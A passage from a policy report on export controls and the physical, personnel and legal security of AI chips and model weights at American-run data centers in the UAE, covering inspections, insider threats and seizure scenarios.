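| Model weights | Store the weights of the most advanced models on devices that no other organization used, and limit how fast data could leave |
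| Staff | Screen everyone with unescorted access and run a program to detect insider threats |
| Supply chain | Track chips in transit, inspect them on arrival, report thefts to BIS within 30 days and stop depending on advanced chips and network equipment from companies in embargoed countries |
| Records | Keep records for five years, report on the chips at each site twice a year and cooperate with BIS audits |

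The twice-yearly reports had to cover chips lost through theft, damage, failure, relocation or resale. If a site had 50,000 H100s in February and 49,400 in August, the operator would have had to explain what happened to the other 600, but BIS would have had to rely on the operator's account.

Some requirements were vague. The operator needed "software and hardware mechanisms" to detect and defeat tampering, but BIS did not specify any. The operator also needed procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, but BIS gave no guidance on what a cloud company could do if soldiers came to take them. The 30-day deadline for reporting a theft was also long, since a smuggler could have a chip running in Shenzhen well before then.

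The limits on model weights were more precise. If someone could copy a model's weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, reviewed interface, such as one that only accepts questions and returns answers. Copying a model with a trillion one-byte weights in six months would require about 63 kilobytes a second, much less than an ordinary home internet connection can carry. A chatbot sending 100 characters a second to each of 1,000 users would exceed that rate, so the requirement would have applied to almost any busy service.

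If the owner of the chips could not vouch for the whole site, BIS also required it to name the other companies involved in running the data center, according to *New BIS License Types C76* (2025). If Khazna employed the guards at a Microsoft site, for example, Microsoft could not have certified that the guards met the standard without naming Khazna.

### What FedRAMP High protects

US agencies use FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, to approve cloud services that will hold government data. Its requirements come from NIST 800-53, a catalog of security measures published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each measure, called a control, can be a guard at a door, a password rule or a training exercise.

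FedRAMP has three levels. The strictest, High, is for systems where a loss of secrecy, accuracy or service could have severe or catastrophic effects, according to Trust Atlas' *FedRAMP High*. The High level includes about 400 controls.

BIS named nine controls that a data center also had to meet. One requires guards at the entrances at all hours. Another requires testers to try to get past the locks and guards, which provides better evidence than a written security plan. A third applies staff security requirements to outside contractors, which matters if a landlord maintains the building.

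FedRAMP is meant to protect a federal agency's data, and a cloud company can do that well while renting other machines to a Chinese front company. A FedRAMP High certificate would help show that intruders could not easily get into Microsoft's servers, but not who Microsoft's customers were or whether all its chips were still there. BIS covered customers and missing chips in separate requirements, but the outside assessors it required each year had to certify only the NIST controls.

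### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a developer's defenses should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional hacker making a moderate effort or looking for easy targets |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers carrying out a routine operation |
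| 5 | The most capable states' hackers carrying out a top-priority operation |

A site at RAND's level 3 should be able to keep model weights from a ransomware gang, but Chinese intelligence could probably steal them if it made a serious effort. BIS did not say which level its 2025 requirements would reach. FedRAMP High, guards and limits on outgoing data would make theft harder, but a company could meet every BIS requirement and still lose its weights to a determined state.

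RAND's security levels cover the theft of model weights, not chips. A data center that runs only open-source models has no secret weights to protect, since anyone can download them, but its chips are still worth stealing. The US government therefore needs to know both what a site stores and how many chips it has before deciding how much security to require.

### Microsoft's security failure in 2023

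A 2023 attack on Microsoft shows why certificates are not enough. Hackers linked to China read email from 22 organizations through Microsoft's cloud, according to a 2024 report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts. One victim was Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, whose department writes the chip rules.

The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge proof that they had logged in. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and Microsoft could not establish how the hackers got the key. The board concluded that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft's Azure cloud had FedRAMP High approval at the time. The board also recommended changes to FedRAMP, including special reviews of approved providers after serious incidents.

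Microsoft accepted the board's findings. It has since tied part of its executives' pay to security, and it reports that it now uses specialized hardware to store such keys and replace them automatically. These changes are sensible, and a key made in 2016 is not a fair measure of the company's present security. But much of the public evidence for the changes comes from Microsoft's own progress reports. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

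The case is a warning specifically about network security. It does not suggest that Microsoft loses track of its servers, and a foreign operator might well have had weaker defenses. But if BIS relies on Microsoft to report problems at its data centers, BIS will not hear about any that Microsoft misses.

### What binds operators now

The 2025 requirements were still in the published regulations in late August 2026, as CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* shows. But BIS was not enforcing them, and it abolished the program for data centers in November.

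The July 2026 rule for the UAE, published in the Federal Register, added no security standard or audit requirement. The rule makes it easier for the eight American companies to import security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for their sites, but does not require them to install any.

It also leaves outsiders unsure where the chips will go. The rule's table has a column for the addresses of G42 and Core42, but the entries are marked only "reserved." BIS says the column is meant to help exporters identify the companies. Under the 2024 program, by contrast, BIS would have approved and published specific locations.

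BIS expects the July rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year across all products. Companies would have less paperwork, but BIS would lose the chance to attach security conditions to the licenses it would have granted.

Some operators may still be bound by conditions they accepted earlier. Under the 2024 program, conditions on an approved site's equipment lapsed if the equipment no longer needed a license. If Microsoft's export licenses worked the same way, the July rule may have released the company's UAE sites from the conditions attached to their chips, but the rule does not settle this.

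The conditions are mostly secret. When the Commerce Department authorized chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, it said the companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the department to publish the requirements to give investors and data center companies more certainty. It suggested that public standards should cover physical security, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries.

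BIS regulations bar the release of information about export license applications unless the commerce secretary or the under secretary in charge of BIS approves it. There is good reason to protect some of this information, such as guard schedules, which an intruder could use. But BIS can publish a standard without revealing how a particular site meets it, as it did with the 2025 requirements.

Only parts of the conditions have become public. Axios reported some of the limits in Microsoft's 2024 license, and Microsoft has disclosed how many chips its licenses cover. G42 has announced its own framework for making the use of its computing power more transparent, but it was still being developed when Avellar and Grunewald described it. None of this would let an outsider check whether a particular building in Abu Dhabi meets the US government's requirements.

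### A visit to a G42 data center

The most detailed independent account of security at one of these sites comes from CSIS researchers who toured a G42 data center in October 2024. They learned that the site used more than 100 controls from the NIST catalog to guard against hackers, insiders and break-ins, and that it had to meet the conditions of a US export license.

These claims fit ordinary commercial practice, but the researchers acknowledged that they could not fully verify them. A visitor on a tour can see guards and locked racks, but cannot tell whether a former employee's password still works or whether a technician has secretly worked for a Chinese company.

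The site is also hard to compare with the standard BIS published three months later. FedRAMP High has about 400 controls, so "more than 100" could mean the site met most of them or only a quarter. The researchers did not report checking chips against a list of serial numbers either.

Microsoft officials also told CSIS that their staff had visited G42 facilities and watched workers remove Huawei equipment. This is useful evidence, because Microsoft's staff could recognize the equipment and had a reason to care about it. But Microsoft was not a neutral inspector, because it was about to put its own business in G42's buildings and needed the US government to approve the chips.

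The visit is modest evidence that the site had the kind of security a large American company would expect. It was not an audit, and it took place before most of the chips now licensed for the UAE could have arrived. The researchers urged the US government to specify what further controls it wanted if it considered commercial ones inadequate.

### How an inspection would work

Avellar and Grunewald describe how BIS or an outside auditor could inspect a data center. Before the visit, the company would provide its export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the employees who would meet the inspectors. The inspectors would check those employees' credentials. They would then compare a random sample of chips with the list, examine the labels for tampering and make sure the machines worked. Finally, they would take photographs marked with the time and location and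 write a report for BIS.

These steps respond to the alleged Super Micro scheme, in which the participants had dummy servers and an impostor ready for the inspectors. Checking that a server works would expose a dummy, and checking credentials in advance would make it harder to send an impostor.

An auditor could also inspect by video. Staff would carry a camera through the building while the auditor told them which aisle to enter and which rack to open. The auditor might ask them to hold up a code that nobody could have known beforehand, making it difficult to use an old recording. But AI can now generate convincing video in real time, so Avellar and Grunewald rate video inspections as less effective than in-person visits. They suggest cameras that cryptographically sign their footage and stand within view of each other, so that anyone who covered one would appear on another.

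### How many chips to check

An inspector can detect a large theft without checking every chip. Suppose 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, or 1 percent, are missing. If the inspector looks for 300 randomly chosen chips, the chance that all of them are there is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 percent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing.

The odds are much worse for smaller thefts.

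| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Chance of finding a gap by checking 300 | Chips to check for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95 percent | About 300 |
| 100 | 26 percent | About 3,000 |
| 10 | 3 percent | About 26,000 |

Repeated visits make an inspector more likely to discover that chips are missing. If 100 chips stay missing and the inspector checks a new random sample of 300 every three months, the chance of discovery rises from 26 percent after one visit to about 70 percent after a year.

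The number of chips an inspector must check depends more on the share missing than on the size of the site. A sample of 300 chips has the same 95 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent loss at the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. But if the campus held 2.5 million to 3 million H100s, 1 percent would be 25,000 to 30,000 chips, about as many as two of Khazna's 30-megawatt buildings would hold. The inspector would have to check about 7,500 chips to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 1,000 out of 2.5 million.

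These calculations assume that the inspector picks individual chips at random. Chips usually come in servers of eight, so the inspector should visit about 300 server locations and check one chip in each. Opening 38 servers and checking all 304 chips inside would be much quicker, but it would be a poor way to find stolen servers. If thieves had taken 125 complete servers out of 12,500, checking 38 server locations would have only about a 32 percent chance of finding a gap, even though 1,000 chips were missing.

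The company must not choose the sample or learn which chips are in it early enough to prepare. If it knew a week in advance which 300 chips an inspector wanted to see, it could borrow them back from whoever had them.

### What a count of chips can miss

A random sample can reveal missing chips only if they are on the list from which it is drawn. If an operator received 100,000 chips, sold 1,000, and gave the inspector a list of the other 99,000, the inspector would find every chip in the sample. BIS would need to compare the operator's list with independent records of what Nvidia and the server builders had delivered.

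BIS currently has only part of the information it needs. Avellar and Grunewald explain that license applications and export filings show how many chips companies have shipped over time, but not how many a site has now. General US recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs, although the abolished program for data centers did. An auditor in Abu Dhabi could therefore have good shipping records and still have to ask the operator which chips it had moved, returned or destroyed.

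The inspection would also miss chips at an undeclared site. International nuclear inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s because they relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities. They later began to consider a much wider range of information about a country. For AI chips, that could mean comparing deliveries with electricity use, satellite images of new buildings and customs records.

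To find out who was using the chips, an auditor would need to compare the operator's billing records with its logs of which machines it had assigned to each customer. A customer that used 760 H100s throughout a 30-day month, enough to reach the limit in BIS's November rule, would account for about 1.5 percent of the chip-hours in a building with 50,000 H100s. The operator could hide that rental by recording the chips as idle or under repair. The auditor would be more likely to notice if it also compared the records with the machines' electricity use.

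A model could be stolen without any of these checks detecting it. To look for theft, an auditor would have to examine network logs and test the site's defenses, which requires different skills from counting chips. BIS should be wary of any single report that claims to cover all of these risks.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the 2025 rule, each data center needed a yearly certificate from a third-party assessment organization, a private company that FedRAMP recognizes to check cloud providers' security. BIS also required the assessor to have already completed a FedRAMP High certification, which would have excluded inexperienced assessors.

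In FedRAMP, the cloud company usually chooses and pays its assessor. An assessor that finds too many problems may lose the customer to a more lenient competitor. It also risks losing its recognition if it approves a company it should have failed, which gives it some reason to be honest, though less if nobody checks its work.

A chip exporter also has a conflict of interest when it does the checking. Nvidia knows its products better than any outside auditor, but it may lose sales if it reports a large buyer to BIS. An American cloud company that audits its own data centers has an even clearer conflict, though it can find problems that an auditor who visits once a year would miss.

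No system currently exists for accrediting outside auditors of chip exports. Avellar and Grunewald support creating one, partly because BIS cannot do all the work itself. The auditors' independence would depend largely on how BIS set up the system. BIS could assign the auditor instead of letting the company choose, charge the company a standard fee, and send its own officials to repeat a few inspections. An auditor would then gain nothing by pleasing Microsoft or G42 and could be caught if it invented results.

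The auditor would also need permission to enter. Under the UAE list, unlike the 2024 program, companies can receive chips without a published commitment to admit inspectors, so BIS would have to rely on private agreements, the operator's cooperation or the threat of removing it from the list.

### BIS's inspectors

In 2023, BIS had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and they were responsible for every kind of controlled product, not just AI chips. BIS has a presence in the UAE, but not necessarily a team that can regularly inspect large data centers there.

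If an inspector needed five minutes to find a server, open it and check one chip, a sample of 300 would take 25 hours. A sample of 3,000 would have a good chance of detecting 100 missing chips out of 100,000, but it would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work for one person. The inspector would still have to compare shipping records, interview staff and investigate any discrepancies.

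The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would completely fix the agency's shortage of resources. They recommend saving visits for high-risk exports and for sites where other checks have found something suspicious.

This would make good use of a small staff, but inspectors would never visit many of the sites. BIS could therefore also inspect a few randomly chosen sites with no known problems. These should include American-run sites, because otherwise BIS could not test its assumption that they are safer.

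## Local staff, contractors and other insiders

An inspection can confirm that a data center's chips are in place on the day of the visit. Between visits, security depends on the people who work at the site or run its servers remotely. Some work for the American operator, but many work for the landlord, a contractor or a supplier.

### Who can reach the chips, the accounts and the models

The table shows roughly what each group could do at a site in leased space, such as Microsoft's in Khazna's buildings. Each group's actual access would depend on the contracts and on how strictly the operator enforced its own rules.

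| Group | Chips and servers | Customer accounts | Stored models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Mostly leave before the chips arrive | No access | No access |
| Guards | Control the doors but should not be able to open the racks | No access | No access |
| Technicians | Install, repair and remove them | Usually no access | Can remove storage drives, which should be encrypted |
| Network suppliers | Handle only their own equipment | Usually no access | Can see traffic, which should be encrypted |
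| Remote administrators | No physical access | Can create accounts and assign machines | Can often reach them |
| Local partner's employees | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

Technicians are the most likely to steal chips because repairs give them a pretext. A guard who let them leave without a search would make theft easier. Remote administrators can affect thousands of servers within minutes, though they cannot physically remove any.

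Builders decide where the doors, cameras and cables go. Khazna planned to finish Microsoft's 100-megawatt building in Ajman in 15 to 18 months, according to CSIS, so it had little time to vet subcontractors.

Network suppliers may have ties that an American operator would rather avoid. In February 2024, the Emirati telecom company e& agreed to work with Huawei on making its infrastructure, including its data centers, more energy efficient. CSIS could not tell whether this would affect American-run sites. The question matters because e& has held a stake in Khazna and has a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon.

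The local partner's employees are the hardest group to generalize about because their access differs by job. At G42, for example, a Core42 engineer working on the government cloud may be able to reach customers' systems that a building manager at Khazna cannot.

### Host governments and the people who live there

An American employer such as Microsoft can pay its technicians well, fire them for misconduct and report them to the FBI. The host government can arrest them, offer them better jobs, appeal to their patriotism or threaten their relatives, whose safety the employer cannot guarantee.

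Hiring foreigners only partly solves this problem. Foreign staff need the UAE government's permission to live in the country, and their home governments may also pressure them or their families.

Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that the Chinese government could use a company's staff for spying by getting an intelligence officer hired or by questioning people who already worked there. He thought Chinese citizens would find it difficult to refuse. Other governments could use the same methods.

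Microsoft would at least know if a host government openly ordered it to hand over data, but if the government secretly recruited a technician, Microsoft might unknowingly keep sending BIS inaccurate reports.

The UAE has a record of covert surveillance. CSIS cites a *Wired* article on years of hacking and mass surveillance by the Emirati government and the company DarkMatter, whose targets included journalists and human rights activists. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it. This history is a reason to ask where G42's employees worked before, but it is not evidence that the UAE has recruited anyone at Microsoft.

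Host countries can also influence whom an operator hires. The UAE has required larger private companies to raise the share of Emirati citizens in their skilled jobs. Such rules have ordinary economic purposes, but they narrow the operator's choice of staff and could make it easier for a government to place someone at a site. A host country might also require guards to hold a local license, limit background checks or forbid employers from rejecting applicants because of their nationality. The last of these could conflict with US conditions such as the limits on Chinese staff in Microsoft's 2024 export license. An operator would benefit from settling these conflicts before it starts building.

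### Twitter employees and Saudi Arabia

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa from 2013 to 2015. According to prosecutors, he gave a Saudi official confidential information about two Saudi dissidents while working in San Francisco. In return, he received a watch worth $42,000 and two payments of $100,000, as Raymond (2026) reports in *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

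A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison that December. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024 but ordered the judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025). Abouammo left prison in June 2025. A year later, the Supreme Court overturned only his conviction for obstructing the investigation, because prosecutors had tried that charge in the wrong state.

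US authorities also accused a second Twitter employee of accessing users' accounts for Saudi Arabia. The Justice Department believes he and an alleged middleman fled there (Collier, 2022, *Former Twitter employee sentenced to more than three years in prison*).

The case shows that a foreign government can recruit staff even at an American company's headquarters. Abouammo was a US citizen who worked in media partnerships rather than as a system administrator. American courts punished him, but only seven years after he left the company, and they could not try the colleague who fled. A technician recruited in Abu Dhabi would already be outside the United States.

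The case is weaker evidence about chips because the Saudi official wanted personal details, which an employee can send in a message. Stealing a server takes more planning and leaves an empty space in a rack.

### Microsoft's engineers in China

In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The department required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft got around this by hiring Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, to enter the engineers' commands for them.

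When an engineer in China took on a maintenance request, an escort in the United States joined a video call. The engineer sent commands, and the escort copied them into the government's system. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions each month. The contractor advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour and required a security clearance but no particular technical skills.

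Many escorts could not tell what the commands did. One told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who helped build the system, agreed that an escort would not notice a harmful program with an innocent name. He thought the escorted engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that escorting at least provided a witness and a recording.

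Microsoft replied that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it had an internal process for reviewing requests. ProPublica did not report any proven attack through the escort system.

Microsoft also said it had told the government about the escorts. But a security plan it submitted to the Defense Department did not mention foreign engineers or its operations in China, according to a copy obtained by ProPublica. The company had used engineers in China for other federal agencies too, including the Commerce Department, which includes BIS.

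In August 2025, the Defense Department responded by sending Microsoft a formal letter of concern, opening an investigation and ordering an outside audit, ProPublica reported. In September, the department banned cloud companies from using staff in China on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers. In December, President Trump signed a law barring anyone based in China or other adversarial countries from the department's cloud systems, according to ProPublica.

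This case is the most troubling of the three for supporters of American operators, because Microsoft chose the arrangement itself. A former Microsoft manager told ProPublica that hiring only US citizens to maintain the federal cloud would have made it too expensive. Microsoft would face similar costs in the UAE, and keeping Chinese staff out of a data center there would not by itself stop engineers in China from maintaining its servers remotely.

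The case shows that officials should ask where an American company's administrators are, though it is not evidence that Microsoft uses engineers in China for its Emirati sites. The US government could force Microsoft to change once it knew about the escorts, but it learned the details from journalists.

### A Google engineer's stolen files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that connects thousands of chips into a supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded them to his own computer.

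During this period, Ding was negotiating a job with one Chinese technology company and founding another. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the trade secret thefts. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former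 Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A company can own and guard a machine without knowing that an employee is using it to steal. Ding copied an average of only about 40 pages a week. For months, the stolen copies were stored on Google's own servers, because his personal account was with Google's cloud service.

But Ding worked in the United States, and he took documents rather than chips or trained models. Safeguards in the chips would not have stopped him. The case is most relevant to another risk of building abroad, that local engineers could learn how an American company runs its clusters and take that knowledge to a competitor.

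### Three incidents in Abu Dhabi

The table covers three things a dishonest insider at an American-run site in Abu Dhabi might do: take a server out of the building, open an account for a forbidden customer or copy a model. For each, it shows what would happen if the government relied only on the operator, and what chip safeguards could add.

| Incident | With an American operator alone | With chip safeguards |
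|---|---|---|
| A technician carries out a server | The operator sees it go offline but may believe a false repair record | Its chips miss their location checks or respond from the wrong place |
| An administrator opens an account for a forbidden customer | Another employee may notice from the customer's documents or the logs | Location checks and attestation still pass |
| An administrator copies a model | The operator may notice unusual access or outgoing data | Encrypted computing can keep the model unreadable, under certain conditions |

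Location checks are most useful in the case of the server because they do not depend on the technician's honesty. If BIS received the results directly, it would know that eight chips had stopped responding, even if the technician had recorded the server as broken. It would not know whether the record was false until someone inspected the server. Only a usage license would eventually stop the chips from working in China.

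Chip safeguards do almost nothing to stop an insider from giving an account to a customer who should be refused, because the chips stay in their racks and run approved firmware. The government has to rely on the operator's staff to check customers, and on other people to check the staff.

A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up about a terabyte, so an insider could copy it onto a drive the size of a thumb. Encrypted computing with attestation could make the copy useless. The developer would send the model to Abu Dhabi encrypted and release the key only to a chip that passed attestation. The chip would decrypt the model in protected memory, where an administrator could not read it.

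This would work only under several conditions:

- The developer, or someone else outside the site, must control the key. If the dishonest administrator can release it, the encryption is useless.
- The protection must cover every part of the server that handles the decrypted model, including the main processor and its connection to the AI chip.
- The developer must check the software that will run the model. Attestation can confirm that the approved program is running, but not that the program is free of flaws that leak the weights.
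- The chips must be new enough to support attestation, which rules out Microsoft's A100s in the UAE.
- Nobody must have broken the chip's protection. A technician has more opportunity to tamper with a server than an administrator who can reach it only over a network.

Encryption could also hide a forbidden customer's work from the operator, so the US government might want to require it for valuable American models but not offer it to every customer by default.

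### Screening and supervision

Companies can screen staff, require two people for sensitive tasks, divide duties and run servers from another country. There is little public evidence of how many thefts these measures prevent, partly because companies rarely disclose failed attempts. The three cases show some ways these measures can fail.

#### Screening

Before hiring someone, an employer can check for false credentials, criminal records or undisclosed jobs. But a check in 2019 would not have shown what Ding would do three years later, so companies need to repeat their checks. They can also look for warning signs, such as an employee copying many documents unrelated to his usual work.

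Background checks are harder abroad because an employer often needs records from the host government, which may be the government trying to place someone at the site. The results also need protection, because a foreign intelligence service could use them to find people with debts or family abroad. According to ProPublica, a breach about a decade ago, attributed to Chinese state hackers, exposed personal information on more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for US security clearances.

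#### Two-person rules

Under a two-person rule, nobody can do a sensitive task alone. Suppose a site has 50 technicians, and each has a 1 percent chance of agreeing to steal chips. The chance that at least one would agree is about 40 percent. The chance that at least two would is about 9 percent, and those two would also have to arrange to work together.

The calculation assumes that the technicians decide independently. A host government that could pressure one of them could probably pressure another, so pairing people with different employers and nationalities would help.

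The second person must also understand the task. Microsoft's escorts saw every command, but many could not tell a repair from an attack. US government guidelines for on-site maintenance already said that escorts should be technically qualified. The two-person rule is easier to apply to hardware, because a guard does not need to know how a GPU works to stop someone from taking one out of the building.

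#### Separation of duties

A company can also divide a task so that no single employee controls all of it. At a data center, the technician who removes a broken GPU should not be able to edit the inventory, and the administrator who assigns machines should not approve new customers. An insider would then have to enlist or deceive a colleague to hide a theft or a forbidden rental.

Leasing space automatically creates some separation between the landlord's staff and the tenant's. If Khazna's guards cannot open the racks and Microsoft's technicians do not control the gate, stealing a server requires someone from each company or a mistake by one of them. But Khazna's majority owner, G42, is also a customer, so Microsoft should not let Khazna's staff approve accounts.

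Records help only if they come from different sources. Ding's badge made it look as if he was in the office when he was in China, but comparing the badge data with travel or login records might have revealed his absence. Senior managers can also override a division of duties. The defendants in the alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme include an executive and another senior employee, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

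#### Administration from abroad

If Microsoft kept the administrator passwords in the United States, the UAE would have less power over the people who could open accounts or reach models. Keeping them there is probably the most useful protection against recruitment by the host government, but it does not protect against other governments. Abouammo and Ding both worked in the United States, and Microsoft's escort system let engineers in China work remotely on American servers.

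The US government should therefore specify where administrators may work, as it now does for the Defense Department's cloud. BIS's July 2026 rule for the UAE has no such requirement.

The operator would still need technicians in Abu Dhabi to replace broken parts. An engineer in the United States could tell a technician which GPU to remove, but would have trouble checking that the technician removed the right one. Cameras and serial-number scans would help.

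## Seizure, legal compulsion and attack in the host country

A host government could openly send soldiers to seize an American-run data center, or it could leave the American company in charge and order it to serve a customer or hand over data. Another country could attack the site, as Iran did with Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in 2026.

There is no public evidence that the UAE plans to seize the chips. But Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* raises the possibility that Gulf states would try to take them if they decided that the United States was not keeping its side of the deals, or that AI had become too important to leave under foreign control.

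### The first hour of a seizure

Suppose Emirati soldiers enter a Microsoft data center in Abu Dhabi. Alarms and cameras would alert administrators in the United States, who could suspend every account, stop the jobs and delete the keys that decrypt stored data. If Microsoft had encrypted the models on its drives and kept the keys outside the UAE, the soldiers could not read the models.

Remote shutdown works only while the site is connected. A government that planned ahead would have the local telecom company cut the cables before seizing the site. The servers would keep running, with their models decrypted in memory, and no command from the United States would reach them. Microsoft could program the servers to erase their keys and shut down after 30 minutes without contact, but then accidental damage to a cable, such as from a ship's anchor, could also shut down the data center.

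Staff on site could cut a data center's main and backup power, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists as a form of emergency shutdown. However, few technicians would want to try this in front of armed soldiers, who could also switch the power back on.

Local authorities can also take control of a data center's electricity for ordinary reasons. After one of Amazon's buildings caught fire in March 2026, the fire department shut off its power and generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn them back on, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

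### The first week

The host's engineers could not log in to Microsoft's software, but they could erase it and install their own. Firmware passwords and an unfamiliar network would slow them down. In a Khazna building, the people who understand the power and cooling might already work for Khazna, the landlord. How long the engineers would need is unknown.

The chips would pass a location check because they would still be in Abu Dhabi. They could also pass attestation if the engineers kept Nvidia's approved firmware. The checks would become useful again if the host sent some of the chips to China. Developers could also refuse to release the keys to more models, which would limit the theft to models already running when the soldiers arrived.

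If the host government seized chips that needed usage licenses, the issuer would refuse to renew the licenses, but the chips would keep working until their allowance ran out. By then the government might have found a way around the licenses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that mechanisms able to resist adversaries may be difficult to design. A government that controlled the data center could also study as many of its chips as it liked in a laboratory.

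### The first year

Without usage licenses, nearly all of the chips would still work a year later, because so few of them break.

After a seizure, American companies would presumably stop supplying spare parts, software updates and newer chips, so the cluster would gradually fall behind even if it kept running. The host might run short of engineers sooner, because many foreign engineers could leave. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent was educated there, compared with nearly 70 percent for the United States.

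### What a seized cluster could compute

G42 once sought 100,000 chips a year, according to Just Security. If a government seized that many H100s, each could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A large training run might use 40 percent of this, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The cluster's speed would be:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the seized cluster could perform about 10²⁶ operations in that time. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. The cluster could repeat that training run in 11 days. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which would take the cluster nearly five months. The strongest models of late 2026 probably needed more, but their developers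 rarely publish the numbers.

A 30-day usage license would therefore let the host train a model like Meta's from 2024 but not one like Grok 4. A shorter license would give the host less computing time but would also give an honest operator less time to fix a renewal problem. The table assumes that the host takes control just after a renewal and that an honest operator normally renews halfway through the term.

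| License term | Operations left for the host | Time to fix a failed renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 15 days |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 45 days |

The issuer could renew different chips on different days, so the host could not seize them all just after renewal. But if the operator always renewed halfway through the term, every chip would still have at least half its allowance and the average would be three-quarters, so the host would lose only a quarter of the operations in the table.

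How the license measures use matters more. Under the design that counts operations, a license for 30 days of work at full speed would give the host 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which it could spread over 75 days.

A one-day license would be reckless for a hospital or a ministry. War could cut the cables and drive out the technicians who might otherwise deliver new licenses by hand, and the chips would stop when the country most needed them. The issuer could instead give weekly licenses to the largest training clusters and 90-day licenses to smaller systems for essential services. Even a weekly license would leave nearly two-thirds of the computing power that Meta used.

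The host could also skip training, download an open-source model, and use it for surveillance or hacking from the first day the machines were running. Even a small allowance would be valuable for that purpose.

Ansari discusses another approach, which is to limit how fast chips can exchange data so that nobody can combine them into a cluster large enough to train the most advanced models. The limit would work from the first minute of a seizure and would not need renewing. But it would prevent the American operator from training large models there, so it would suit only sites meant for everyday services. No chips with such built-in limits exist yet.

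### Russian planes and a Dutch chipmaker

The closest precedent for seizing a cluster may be Russia's seizure of passenger planes. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European sanctions required leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines. More than 400 foreign-owned planes were in Russia, and in March it passed a law that let the airlines register them there and keep flying them. Boeing and Airbus stopped providing parts and support, but the airlines kept many of the planes flying by taking parts from others and buying parts through third countries.

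Like a GPU cluster, a plane is expensive and depends on a foreign manufacturer. The Russian case suggests that cutting off spare parts would degrade a seized cluster slowly rather than stop it. A host could take even more risks with GPUs than with planes, because a GPU failure wouldn't kill anyone. However, an AI chip is nearly worthless after ten years, when a plane can still do its job well.

A government can also take over a company instead of a building. In July 2023, Russia put the local businesses of the French food company Danone and the Danish brewer Carlsberg under state management. Russia got both the factories and workers who knew how to run them. If the UAE did this to Microsoft's local subsidiary, it could give orders to the technicians, but it would not get passwords held only in the United States.

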